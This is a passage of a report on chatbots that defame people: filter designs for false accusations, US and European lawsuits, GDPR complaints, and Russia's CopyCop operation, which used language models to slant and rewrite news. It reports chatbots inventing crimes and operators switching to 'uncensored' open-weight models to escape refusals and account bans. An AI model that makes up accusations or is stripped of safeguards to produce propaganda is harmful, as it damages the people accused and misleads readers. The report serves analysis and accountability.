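2. An employee checks, for example by searching a news database and the web.
3. The company adds the false claim to a table of claims that its chatbot should not make.
4. From then on, an output filter compares each answer with the table and removes anything that matches.

The company needs to write the filter only once. It can then add a line to the table for each later notice, without changing the language model. Volokh doubts that a company could plausibly call this too difficult. He argues that a company that can build a model that scores near the 90th percentile on the bar exam can probably check whether an answer links a particular person to an embezzlement conviction. He would put the burden on the company to prove otherwise, for instance by showing that the system would need a large staff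 of moderators.

The second step limits what the scheme can do. It is easy when the chatbot has invented a source, or when a court record shows that someone else was convicted. But if a credible newspaper has made an accusation and the person accused denies it, Volokh is inclined to think the company shouldn't have to investigate. Someone whom a credible newspaper had wrongly accused would therefore get no block. Without this exception, though, an embezzler could get an accurate report blocked by denying it.

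### Recognising the claim when it returns

The fourth step is the hard one technically. Suppose the company accepts Venning's notice and adds this entry to the table: "In 2019 a court convicted Dora Venning, the charity's bookkeeper, of embezzlement." A crude filter might block every answer that contains the words "Venning", "convicted" and "embezzlement":

| Later answer | Correct decision | Crude filter |
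|---|---|---|
| "A court convicted Venning, the bookkeeper, of embezzlement." | Block | Blocks |
| "Venning, the bookkeeper, went to prison for stealing from the charity." | Block | Passes |
| "Police charged Venning, the bookkeeper, with forging cheques." | Block | Passes |
| "No court has ever convicted Venning, the bookkeeper, of embezzlement." | Pass | Blocks |
| "Venning complained after a chatbot wrote that a court had convicted her of embezzlement." | Pass | Blocks |
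| "A court convicted Dora Venning, a travel agent, of embezzlement." | Pass | Blocks |

The second answer is a paraphrase. Chatbots word their answers differently each time, so Volokh expects the filter may have to do more than search for words. A language model could check whether the answer is about the same person as the entry and means the same thing. That would probably catch the story about prison.

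The third answer is harder to block because it is a new falsehood. Forging cheques isn't embezzlement, and a charge isn't a conviction, so a filter that compared the meanings accurately would let it through. Starbuck's complaint describes this kind of change. Meta's chatbot first said that he had been at the riot, then within days said that he had gone inside the building and filmed there. An entry for the first claim might have caught the second, but it would probably have missed the guilty plea that the voice feature invented later. The company could write a broader entry covering any accusation of dishonesty against Venning. But if she stole from an employer years later, the filter would block true reports of the theft until somebody updated the table.

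The last three answers are true. To let them through, the filter has to identify who the sentence is about and whether it asserts the claim, denies it or reports a dispute over it. Language models can often do this, but GPT-5.5 made mistakes of this kind when Zhang, He and colleagues tested it on written rules. Hood's case would be a difficult test because the true and false accounts both connect him with bribery at Note Printing Australia, and differ mainly in whether he committed the crime or reported it.

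This is why Volokh expects such a filter to block both too much and too little. Stricter matching lets more paraphrases through, and looser matching blocks more true reports, a trade-off similar to the one in setting a threshold for hateful text. He thinks the law should require reasonable steps, not perfect ones, and that the filter should still be "fairly reliable". That reliability is a prediction, since no published test appears to measure the recall or false positive rate of a filter like this.

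Volokh is not very worried about people who deliberately work around the filter. He argues that most of the damage comes from people who just want to know about someone, and that anyone who has to trick a chatbot into answering will probably realise the answer is unreliable. His argument is reasonable for the employer but less reassuring about Venning's former colleague, who could post the answer on Facebook, where readers wouldn't know how the colleague got it.

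### Who gets a block

Techdirt criticizes OpenAI's blocks as an easy way to avoid nuisance legal threats. It argues that removing the names of people who threaten the company rewards those who complain loudest, and that the approach can't work for everyone a chatbot might defame. Techdirt would rather hold users liable when they publish a chatbot's false claims without checking them, just as people are usually responsible for misusing other tools.

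But a false answer can do harm even if no user publishes it. If an employer reads a false answer about Venning and hires someone else, Techdirt's rule would leave her with nobody to hold responsible, because the employer published nothing. Suing the company may not help her much either. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says that the early American cases against AI companies are struggling and that people may have limited recourse. For someone in her position, a block may be the only remedy, and a threat may be the only way to get the company's attention.

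Techdirt's objection is stronger against name blocks than against Volokh's design. A name block removes everything about a person, including accurate criticism, so a politician with a real scandal would have good reason to ask for one. Volokh's design requires evidence that a particular statement is false, and blocks only that statement. The known cases also don't show that threats reliably get a name blocked. Walters sued and his name stayed unblocked, while Turley's name was blocked even though he never sued.

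### Retraining, search and withdrawal

Companies have other ways to respond, though there is little evidence about which of them work. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, each represented by one news article. They used a language model to extract the reported responses and sort them into types. Among the 6,893 entries they classified, these were some of the shares that included each type of response, depending on the database:

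| Reported response | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Investigating the incident | 30% to 43% |
| Legal or regulatory action | 34% to 45% |
| Restricting the system or its use | 20% to 25% |
| Denying responsibility or avoiding the issue | 3% to 4% |

The entries cover every kind of AI failure, not just false accusations, and news outlets report lawsuits more readily than quiet repairs. Denial is probably undercounted, because a company that ignores a complaint rarely makes the news. The labels are also imperfect. One entry, about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of serious crimes, was labelled as a restriction, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of a different product. Popchanovska and colleagues recorded what companies reportedly did, but did not test whether it prevented further harm.

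Retraining could in principle correct the model itself, and so improve every product that uses it. Meta told Fox News Digital that it had released updates to its models after Starbuck's complaint, but it did not specify in its published statement what had changed. Companies usually keep their records of retraining internal. Retraining is also an awkward way to remove one falsehood because, as Techdirt points out about Scorza's request, a language model is not a database with an entry on each person that somebody can delete.

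A company can also add search to its chatbot, though a chatbot that searches can still repeat a gossip site's mistake. In the Norwegian case, the reported fix was to have ChatGPT search current news articles. The man still complained to Norway's data protection authority with the help of noyb, a digital rights group, and Popchanovska and colleagues found no report of a decision.

Reports of a dispute can help correct the record. According to Starbuck's complaint, ChatGPT and Grok generated answers stating that he had not been at the riot and identifying Meta's chatbot as the source of the false claim. Those answers presumably drew on public accounts of his complaint. A name block would have stopped that correction, as would a claim filter that couldn't distinguish a report of a falsehood from the falsehood itself.

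The most drastic repair is to withdraw the system. In 2025 Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after Gemma produced the false accusation against a US senator described earlier. Visitors to the site could no longer get false accusations from Gemma, but they also lost every harmless use of it there. Google kept Gemma available through its interface for developers. Gemma is also an open-weight model, so anyone who had downloaded a copy could keep running it, with no name block, no table of false claims and nobody at Google to receive a notice.

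## Do courts expect companies to filter out false allegations?

No American court appears to have ordered an AI company to filter out a false allegation. As of October 2025, none had awarded damages over a chatbot's output either, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. There have been few chances to do so. Volokh, who keeps a running list of these suits in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, has counted at least nine. Four of them show what a claimant has to prove, and why a notice matters so much:

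| Case | Claimant | Fault to prove | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Radio host, a public figure | Actual malice | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Activist, a public figure | Actual malice | Going ahead |
| Keene v. Google | Former FBI operative, a limited public figure | Actual malice | Partly going ahead |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Solar company, apparently not a public figure | Probably negligence | Back in state court, no ruling on the claim itself |

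### Walters v. OpenAI: one reader who did not believe it

*Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes how ChatGPT falsely accused Mark Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who sat on the foundation's board, was researching its lawsuit against Washington state's attorney general. He pasted parts of the court papers into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. He then pasted a link to the papers instead. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after he tried several more times, it produced a summary containing the accusation. Riehl knew within an hour and a half that the accusation was false.

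Walters sued in Georgia and lost without a trial, on three separate grounds. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it couldn't read the link, and a knowledge cutoff date earlier than the lawsuit he was asking about. OpenAI's terms of use warned of errors, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge found that such a user would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it".

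This does not establish that warnings always protect the company. Riehl had a specific warning about the document he was asking about, and he had inside knowledge of the foundation. An employer who asks about Dora Venning would see only a general notice that chatbots make mistakes. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* also notes that the imagined reader in the legal test has "time for reflection", but an employer with fifty applications to read may not take that time.

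The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI had been careless to release a product it knew would make things up. The judge replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, and Georgia law requires negligence. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done and evidence that OpenAI had done less. He offered no evidence of either, and he did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Because he failed to show negligence, he could not show actual malice either.

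This part of the ruling matters most for filter design. The judge did not decide whether a reasonable company would check accusations against evidence, because Walters had not shown that any particular procedure was standard or necessary. A better-prepared claimant could bring an engineer to testify that a filter like the one Volokh proposes was practical and that the company chose not to build it. Goldman's blog points out that if courts measure care by industry practice, OpenAI will nearly always meet the standard because it more or less sets the practice, while smaller companies may not.

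The third ground was the lack of damage, since Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him. He had also never asked OpenAI to correct it, which ruled out punitive damages under Georgia law. The case therefore leaves open how a court would treat a company that ignored such a request. AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that the outcome encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. It gives them less reason to fix those faults, since a warning costs far less than a filter.

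### Starbuck v. Google: letters before the statements

Robby Starbuck, the activist who complained about Meta's chatbot, has a stronger record of giving notice. Meta settled with him, according to Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. He sued Google in October 2025.

Judge Adams's opinion in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) sets out Starbuck's account, which the Delaware court had to accept as true at this stage. In December 2023, Starbuck posted on X that Google's Bard chatbot was making false claims about him, tagging Google and several of its leaders. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but ten weeks later she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and both letters reached its legal department. His suit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI products generated after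 those letters, between 14 August and 17 October. They include invented criminal convictions, and Google does not contend that any of the 22 is true.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that anyone else received the statements, that Google acted with actual malice, or that he suffered damage. On 24 July 2026 Adams rejected all three arguments. The test was lenient, because a complaint survives in Delaware if success is possible, even if it isn't probable. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Google did anything wrong. Adams even accepted for now a statement by Google's chatbot that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Chatbots invent figures easily, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) calls such "admissions" red herrings.

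The letters are much better evidence. Adams noted that a refusal to retract a false statement can support a finding of actual malice. To win, Starbuck must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular people responsible for the output acted with actual malice. Google objected that the letters went to its lawyers rather than its engineers, but Adams would not assume that the lawyers have no part in policing the output. A company that argues its engineers did not know may therefore have to explain why nobody passed such letters on to them.

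The contents of the letters could decide the case, but neither side has shown them to the court. Four of the 22 statements repeat the false claim that Starbuck took part in the Capitol riot. If the letters listed that claim, a filter that blocked it might have stopped all four. Many of the other statements differ in their supposed accusers and accusations, so a filter that matched only reported claims would have missed some of them. Google could argue that it could not have known in advance that those were false. Starbuck could answer that by August 2025 the company knew its products were inventing crimes about him, and should have withheld any accusation against him that lacked a real source.

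Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams found no binding case that required this in a complaint. The issue will probably come up again after both sides exchange evidence, because ignoring a letter looks worse if a workable filter was available.

### Keene v. Google: the same claim a year later

James Keene, whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 an Overview falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that contained no such claim. He says that he complained to Google twice that month, and that the company apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI.

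In September 2026 Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let part of the case proceed. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that false statements had continued until late September, sixteen months after his first complaint. Google had not yet responded when Bot Mutiny reported on the filing.

The new allegations are not equally strong. Keene says that in June 2026 an Overview again described him as serving a life sentence. He had reported that claim a year earlier, and a claim that has already been reported is the easiest kind for a filter to recognise. In July, an Overview called him a gun dealer, which he also denies. Google could argue that his first notice gave it no reason to doubt this different accusation.

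### Wolf River Electric v. Google: a business that lost customers

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 after AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, no government had ever sued Wolf River, and its sales staff noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had backed out because of what they found on Google.

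The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes an example from the complaint, in which a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even though Wolf River's chief executive had said the claim was false. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. So far the courts have ruled only on where to hear the case. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. No later ruling appears to have been published.

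Volokh thinks the lost business and the company's apparent status as a private figure make this case considerably stronger than some earlier ones. The case could also matter more for filters than the other three. Wolf River alleges that Google cited numerous sources and that none of them contained the claim. A filter that compared each accusation with the pages cited for it could have caught this before anyone complained. If the Minnesota court found that reasonable care includes such a check, companies would have to look for false accusations without waiting for a notice.

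### Do disclaimers protect the company?

In Keene's case, Google argued that ordinary users would not take its AI Overviews as fact because of the accompanying disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). If a disclaimer were enough, there would be no grounds left to sue, according to Goldman's blog. Google's argument is also hard to reconcile with the product's purpose, since few people would read a search summary if they thought it told them nothing reliable.

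Volokh argues in Reason that a statement can be defamatory even when readers know there is a considerable risk of error, because people often act on rumours. An employer who thought it 30% likely that Venning had stolen from a charity would probably hire someone else to keep the books. Volokh also quotes a warning that made-up answers can become more dangerous as models get more truthful, because users learn to trust them. The reasoning in Walters will become harder to sustain as people rely on AI more, according to Inforrm, a British media-law blog. Wolf River's customer left even after the chief executive specifically denied the allegation, so a warning in small print would probably have made no difference.

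Neither Adams nor Durkin would decide the point early. Adams did not know which disclaimer Google had shown to whom, and Durkin found that the parties disputed whether one appeared at all. A company that wants to use this defence will need records of what each user saw. Adams also noted that Delaware law does not require a reader to have believed the statement, so Riehl's disbelief would help Google less there. A reader's disbelief might help a company more in England, where a claimant has to show serious harm. According to Inforrm, that will probably be difficult when the only reader didn't believe the statement.

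### What if the user elicited the statement?

Google first responded to Starbuck's suit by saying that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot to produce something misleading. Feiner reports that Google, in its court filing, accused him of misusing developer tools to induce the false statements. The defence has some force, because if Starbuck extracted a falsehood about himself and nobody else received it, it was never published in the legal sense. Volokh distinguishes people whom the statements might have deceived from people who already knew they were false and were only investigating.

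Starbuck says that two people asked him about false claims from Google's AI, and that one of them seemed to believe its claims about the riot. Starbuck's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the two would eventually have to be named and questioned. A company's record of prompts could help settle such disputes by showing whether somebody asked a neutral question or kept prompting the AI until it produced an accusation.

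### Does a company know anything before a notice?

The companies' best argument against fault is that no employee read the answer before the user did. In Walters, the judge found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output Riehl received would probably be false. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented accusations, but the judge held that knowing a product makes mistakes is not negligence.

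Once a company receives a notice, however, it knows about a particular falsehood. Volokh thinks Google's alleged failure to act after Starbuck's letters might be enough to show actual malice. A rule that depended entirely on notice would leave the first victim of each falsehood without a remedy. It would also give companies a reason to block every mention of a person's name, since that is the easiest way to be sure of never repeating the claim. Negligence law could provide part of the missing remedy for private people if courts accept that it is reasonable to expect some checks before anyone complains, such as comparing an accusation with its sources.

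### Does platform immunity cover text that a model writes?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If Venning's former colleague posts a lie about her on Facebook, she can sue the colleague but generally not Meta. The protection does not cover content that the service helped to create.

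In the Hoover Institution's recorded discussion *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Volokh argues that this rules out immunity for AI-generated text. When a chatbot invents a conviction, no other person has supplied the false claim. The argument for immunity is that a model rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's prompt, much as a search engine displays extracts from web pages. That argument is plausible when an answer quotes a gossip site word for word, but much less so for Wolf River if none of the cited pages mentioned a lawsuit.

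The Starbuck ruling doesn't settle the matter, because Google's three arguments did not include immunity and, for the purposes of the motion, Google accepted that an AI system's output can be defamatory. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes *Bouck*, a related decision about social media advertising, in which the court let claims go ahead on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. That decision also came at an early stage and does not bind other courts.

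If courts do distinguish between quoting and composing, companies will have an odd incentive to quote false allegations rather than summarize them. Quoting the gossip site's lie about Venning might be safe, but summarizing the same page would not be, even though an employer would learn the same falsehood either way.

### The European route

A German court has gone further than the American courts. On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google to repeat specific false claims about two publishers in AI Overviews. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* calls it the first German ruling to hold Google directly responsible for the content of its Overviews. The injunction is close to an order to filter, but it covers only those claims.

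The Overviews had linked the publishers to scams. According to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*, Google's system had confused them with other companies under suspicion. The court rejected the defence that users can check an Overview for themselves. Google could hardly blame users' wording either, because its autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" to the publishers' names (UTS, 2026). The court also held that an algorithm's statements don't have the free speech protection of a person's opinions. Security Management reports that Google told Ars Technica most Overviews are accurate and that it would appeal.

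People in Europe can also use data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. A person who complains to a regulator doesn't have to prove that a statement damaged their reputation or that anyone acted with malice. The law covers living people but not companies, so it would not have helped the Munich publishers.

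Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely accused of serious crimes, complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025 with noyb's help. ChatGPT had mixed the invented crimes with correct details about his home town and children, so the answer was clearly about him. He asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output, adjust its model and pay a fine. No decision appears to have been published.

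The complaint raises the question of whether a language model itself stores personal data, which could determine whether output filters are enough in Europe. noyb argues that a company can't comply by hiding a falsehood from users while its system goes on processing it internally. But Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data at all, so people's rights apply to what goes into a system and what comes out. On that view, a filter that reliably stopped the false claim might satisfy the law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said later that year that whether a model contains personal data depends on the model.

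Blocking a person's name may not meet the GDPR's accuracy requirement either. In an earlier noyb complaint about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI reportedly said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

Edwards and Binns, who compared the two routes in 2024, considered libel law a possible but not ideal remedy, because it differs from country to country and focuses on compensating for past harm instead of preventing more. They thought the rights to correction and erasure might offer more meaningful protection, but were unsure whether companies could technically comply. They also criticized both routes for leaving each victim to find the falsehood and pursue it alone. The Munich injunction addresses part of their criticism of libel law because it aims to prevent future harm, but it protects only the two publishers who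 went to court.

### Hate speech laws

Most hate speech laws apply to publication. The European Union's 2008 decision concerns public incitement, so it would normally not cover a hateful answer that a chatbot shows to one user. A user who posted the answer publicly could be committing a crime. China regulates the output itself. Its 2023 rules for public generative AI services forbid content that promotes ethnic hatred or discrimination, and a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it and improve the model. American law mostly prohibits neither the output nor the post. The distinction between output and publication is harder to apply to Grok's replies on X, because the system published each one as soon as it had written it.

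## How do bulk operations collect, rewrite and publish text?

Most of the harm described so far starts when one person asks a chatbot one question. In a bulk operation, software produces articles day and night, and nobody needs to read them before they are published.

In the best-documented example, a Russian operation takes articles from real news outlets, has a language model rewrite or translate them with a political slant, and publishes them on sites that pose as newspapers. It mixes in a much smaller number of fabricated stories, which often accuse politicians of crimes. Friendly social media accounts then spread these fabricated stories.

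Microsoft's analysts originally named the operation Storm-1516, but have called it Neva Flood since March 2025. Recorded Future, a company that monitors online threats, calls it CopyCop in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, uses CopyCop for the network of websites and Storm-1516 for the wider operation behind the fabricated stories. Its 2025 report, published by its parent body, the SGDSN, covers 77 operations between August 2023 and March 2025.

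Several governments and research groups blame Russia. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) attributes all 77 operations to Russian actors. According to DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), the US Treasury has sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, for directing and subsidising disinformation about candidates in the 2024 US election.

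Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Moscow, very likely runs the websites with support from the think tank and Russian military intelligence. In 2024 Dougan said he owned several of the sites but denied that they belonged to a Russian influence operation. In November 2026 hackers published data from his devices. Hock's *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (2026) reports that the data confirms the think tank financed his work.

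### DCWeekly before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DCWeekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and had invented journalists. The site ran for more than two years without AI and then started using it, which allows an unusually clear before-and-after comparison.

Until 20 September 2023, DCWeekly copied articles word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. The operators changed little except the name of the source. From that date the wording was new, but Wack and colleagues could often match an article to one with the same facts, quotations and pictures that Fox News or a Russian state outlet had published the same day. One article from 20 September still contained a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

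The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, an average of about 94 a day. After the switch, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers left out the two months before the switch, when the site had slowed down, because including them would have exaggerated the change.

Copying an article word for word is already quick, so faster writing can't fully explain the increase. A better explanation may be that copying works only if the source already has the right slant, which had limited DCWeekly to a few partisan sites. A language model can add the slant, so the operators could also use mainstream news and translate Russian articles. They also had a model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use, and some scores appeared in the published text by mistake. Wack and colleagues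 cannot rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as their staffing.

The subjects of the articles changed too. The researchers used a classifier to score how strongly each one mentioned a topic, from 0 to 1. Between June and October 2023, the average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. The war between Israel and Hamas began in October, but the increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of Israel and Ukraine.

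They also measured the mix of topics with entropy, which is 0 when an article covers a single topic and higher when it divides its attention among several:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

Here *p*₁ is the share of the article about the first of 28 topics, and so on. An article split evenly between two topics scores about 0.69. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Wack and colleagues interpret this as a wider range of subjects, but it shows only that individual articles mixed more topics. The change of sources is more direct evidence that the site as a whole covered more subjects.

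The researchers tested whether the extra volume made the propaganda less effective by showing 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. They asked how far people agreed with each article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Both sets made readers more likely to agree. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but neither that difference nor the difference in credibility was statistically significant.

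The result suggests that DCWeekly's operators more than doubled their output without a noticeable loss of quality. A small difference could still exist, since the test used only twenty articles on one subject. The researchers also asked respondents to read the articles, so the result doesn't show how many people would have found DCWeekly on their own.

### CopyCop's first websites

In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DCWeekly as part of a Russian operation. Within months the operators had about a dozen connected sites, with names such as the Boston Times and the Miami Chronicle.

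By March 2024, Recorded Future had counted a cumulative total of more than 19,000 articles on the network, excluding DCWeekly's. The earliest registration date it lists for the sites is 19 January 2024, so much of the total probably built up in about ten weeks.

The articles came from Fox News, Al Jazeera, the French outlets La Croix and TV5Monde, and Russian media. Analysts at Recorded Future traced some of them through picture file names that still contained the original Russian headlines. More than 90 articles on one British-themed site contained the operators' request for a version hostile to President Emmanuel Macron's government. All of these came from the two French outlets, which suggests that the operators wrote different instructions for different sources. Other leftover notes listed American politicians to praise or disparage, and many pointed to the use of OpenAI's models.

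Each site appeared to upload articles automatically every hour. Recorded Future also found a smaller number of human-written articles, which were the ones that established Russian networks chose to spread.

Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) describes how the operators expanded their network after the company published its first findings on 9 May. They acquired 120 new web addresses, nearly all between 10 and 12 May, and moved much of the network from Russian to American servers. They gave most of the new sites exactly ten invented journalists each. Recorded Future counted 1,041 of these journalists, with biographies that a language model had almost certainly written.

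The new sites could publish a rewritten article within 24 hours of the original. For example, an Epoch Times article from 16 May appeared on two CopyCop sites the next day, with a different headline and wording on each. Both sites used the same picture, and its file name revealed the source.

The operators left fewer traces of AI in these articles, but more than 250 of them, across 58 sites, still had headlines beginning "Special Report" followed by a two-digit number. For the same news story, the number varied from site to site.

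### Hundreds of sites and a self-run model

In September 2025 Recorded Future reported at least 200 more sites, most of them French-themed. It put the year's total at over 300, including 94 German-themed sites it had reported in February, although the two minimum figures add up to 294. Many of the German-themed sites probably date from 2024 rather than 2025, since the operators registered more than a hundred addresses for their German campaign between 19 November 2024 and 5 January 2025, according to the SGDSN report.

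Translation let CopyCop reach new countries. A group of sites posing as a fact-checking organisation published in languages the network had not used before, including Turkish and Swahili.

Only six of the 35 new American-themed sites had published CopyCop's own fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 kept publishing only rewritten news. Recorded Future thinks the operators build sites in batches and leave them running until they need somewhere to publish a targeted story.

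By this time the operators had also stopped relying on commercial AI services, according to Recorded Future. It found several signs that they were running open-weight models on their own servers:

- The Washington Post reported in October 2024 that Russian military intelligence had helped obtain a server for generating text and deepfakes.
- At a public meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained of Western bias in existing models and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama.
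- A leftover message in a February 2025 article gave January 2023 as the limit of the model's knowledge, close to the date for a Llama 3 model.

The last sign is the weakest, because models often give the wrong date when describing themselves. Together, though, the signs make the switch very likely. It probably happened after the spring of 2024, when the leftover notes still pointed to OpenAI.

The switch freed the operators from OpenAI's refusals and account bans, but it had a drawback. People make an "uncensored" model by altering an open-weight one so that it no longer refuses requests, and this can also make it worse at following instructions. Some articles that CopyCop published as news included generated text stating that the source text was unclear, followed by a request for more information.

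In 2026, DFRLab traced the websites and servers behind Storm-1516's interference in Armenia's elections. In October, the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press found a fake copy of its own site carrying a false story that blamed Ukraine for a Russian strike on the city of Kramatorsk (Shandra, 2026, *A Russian disinformation campaign cloned Euromaidan Press to blame Ukraine*). Researchers linked the copy to Storm-1516. Copying a real outlet lets a campaign exploit readers' existing trust instead of building a reputation for an invented newspaper. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian use of real outlets' names for fake stories rose by 850% in a year.

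### Instructions left in the articles

Much of the evidence so far consists of odd sentences that analysts happened to notice. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) searched for such sentences systematically. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites, covering December 2024 to December 2025, and compared them with 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from 12 mainstream French news sources.

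A language model read each CopyCop article and looked for text that another model had left behind by mistake. It found such traces on 50 of the 84 sites, in three forms:

| Trace | Articles |
|---|---|
| The model comments on its instructions or the source article | 115 |
| The model claims to be an expert, for example with 30 years' experience | 81 |
| English words or sentences appear in a French article | 42 |

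The three forms together account for 238 articles, or about 9% of the collection. This number is approximate because Icard and colleagues didn't check the model that detected them against human judgments. Some forms are also stronger evidence of a language model than others. An invitation to subscribe in English might come from a website template, and the claims of expertise came mainly from one site, but the comments are much harder to explain without a language model.

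One article began with a comment from the model, a checklist of how it had carried out ten instructions. According to the checklist, the model had translated and reworded an existing article, removed references to other news outlets, condemned the French and Ukrainian leaders, and praised Vladimir Putin. The checklist describes the source text before the changes, so it shows the stages of production in order.

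It also shows how a model can add criticism that the source article gives no basis for. One instruction applied only if the source mentioned France's economic problems. The model wrote that the source didn't mention them, but that it had included some criticism of the global economy's effect on France anyway. Another article in the collection, about thefts of expensive bicycles, included an accusation that Macron's government was making an economic crisis worse by ignoring the thefts. Most of this slant is opinion rather than defamation.

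A checklist in one article can't prove that the operators used the same instructions for all 2,646. Icard and colleagues therefore checked whether the whole collection had the features that such instructions would produce:

| Measure | CopyCop articles | Mainstream articles |
|---|---|---|
| Articles that share more than half their sentences with another article | nearly 10% | 2.5% |
| Average share of sentences that contain a quotation | 11% | 32% |
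| Objectivity score, from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The heavy overlap excludes exact duplicates, so it shows how much text the operators recycled in articles they partly changed. The lack of quotations fits an instruction to remove references to other media, since removing a newspaper's name may also remove the interviews it conducted. The objectivity score compares markers such as names, dates and numbers with markers of opinion, and the CopyCop average was lower in 19 of 20 topics. Three separate language models also rated the CopyCop articles as more negative in tone.

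These differences are useful evidence because they match the leaked instructions. Alone, they would not show that a machine wrote the articles, because the two collections differ in purpose as well as authorship, and a human propagandist might also quote few people and express many opinions. The collection from the sites is incomplete because they were already disappearing when the researchers gathered it, and all 84 have since closed.

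### Which model wrote the articles?

Icard and colleagues also tested Recorded Future's conclusion that the operators used Llama 3. Their method relies on the fact that language models tend to make fewer changes when rewriting machine-written text than human text. If a Llama 3 model wrote the articles, it should change them less than it changes ordinary newspaper articles.

They had seven models rewrite every article in both collections several times and measured how similar each new version was to the original:

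similarity = 1 − (number of character changes ÷ length of the longer text)

If the longer version has 1,000 characters and turning one version into the other takes 300 single-character changes, the similarity is 0.70. All three Llama 3 models changed the CopyCop articles less than the mainstream ones, as Recorded Future's theory predicts. But so did Mistral and Zephyr, which is based on Mistral, and the difference was largest for Mistral. Google's Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no significant difference.

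The test is therefore evidence that the operators used Llama 3, but it doesn't rule out other models. The operators may have used Mistral as well, or the Llama and Mistral models may react similarly to any machine-written text. A model that the researchers didn't test could also have fitted better. Each model took an average of 95.5 hours of processor time to rewrite both collections, which limited how many models the researchers could try.

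The best-supported claim is that language models wrote or rewrote many of the articles. There is also fairly strong evidence that the operators ran an open-weight model themselves, since both Dougan's statements and the leftover messages suggest they did. The exact model remains uncertain.

### Hateful text in a rewritten article

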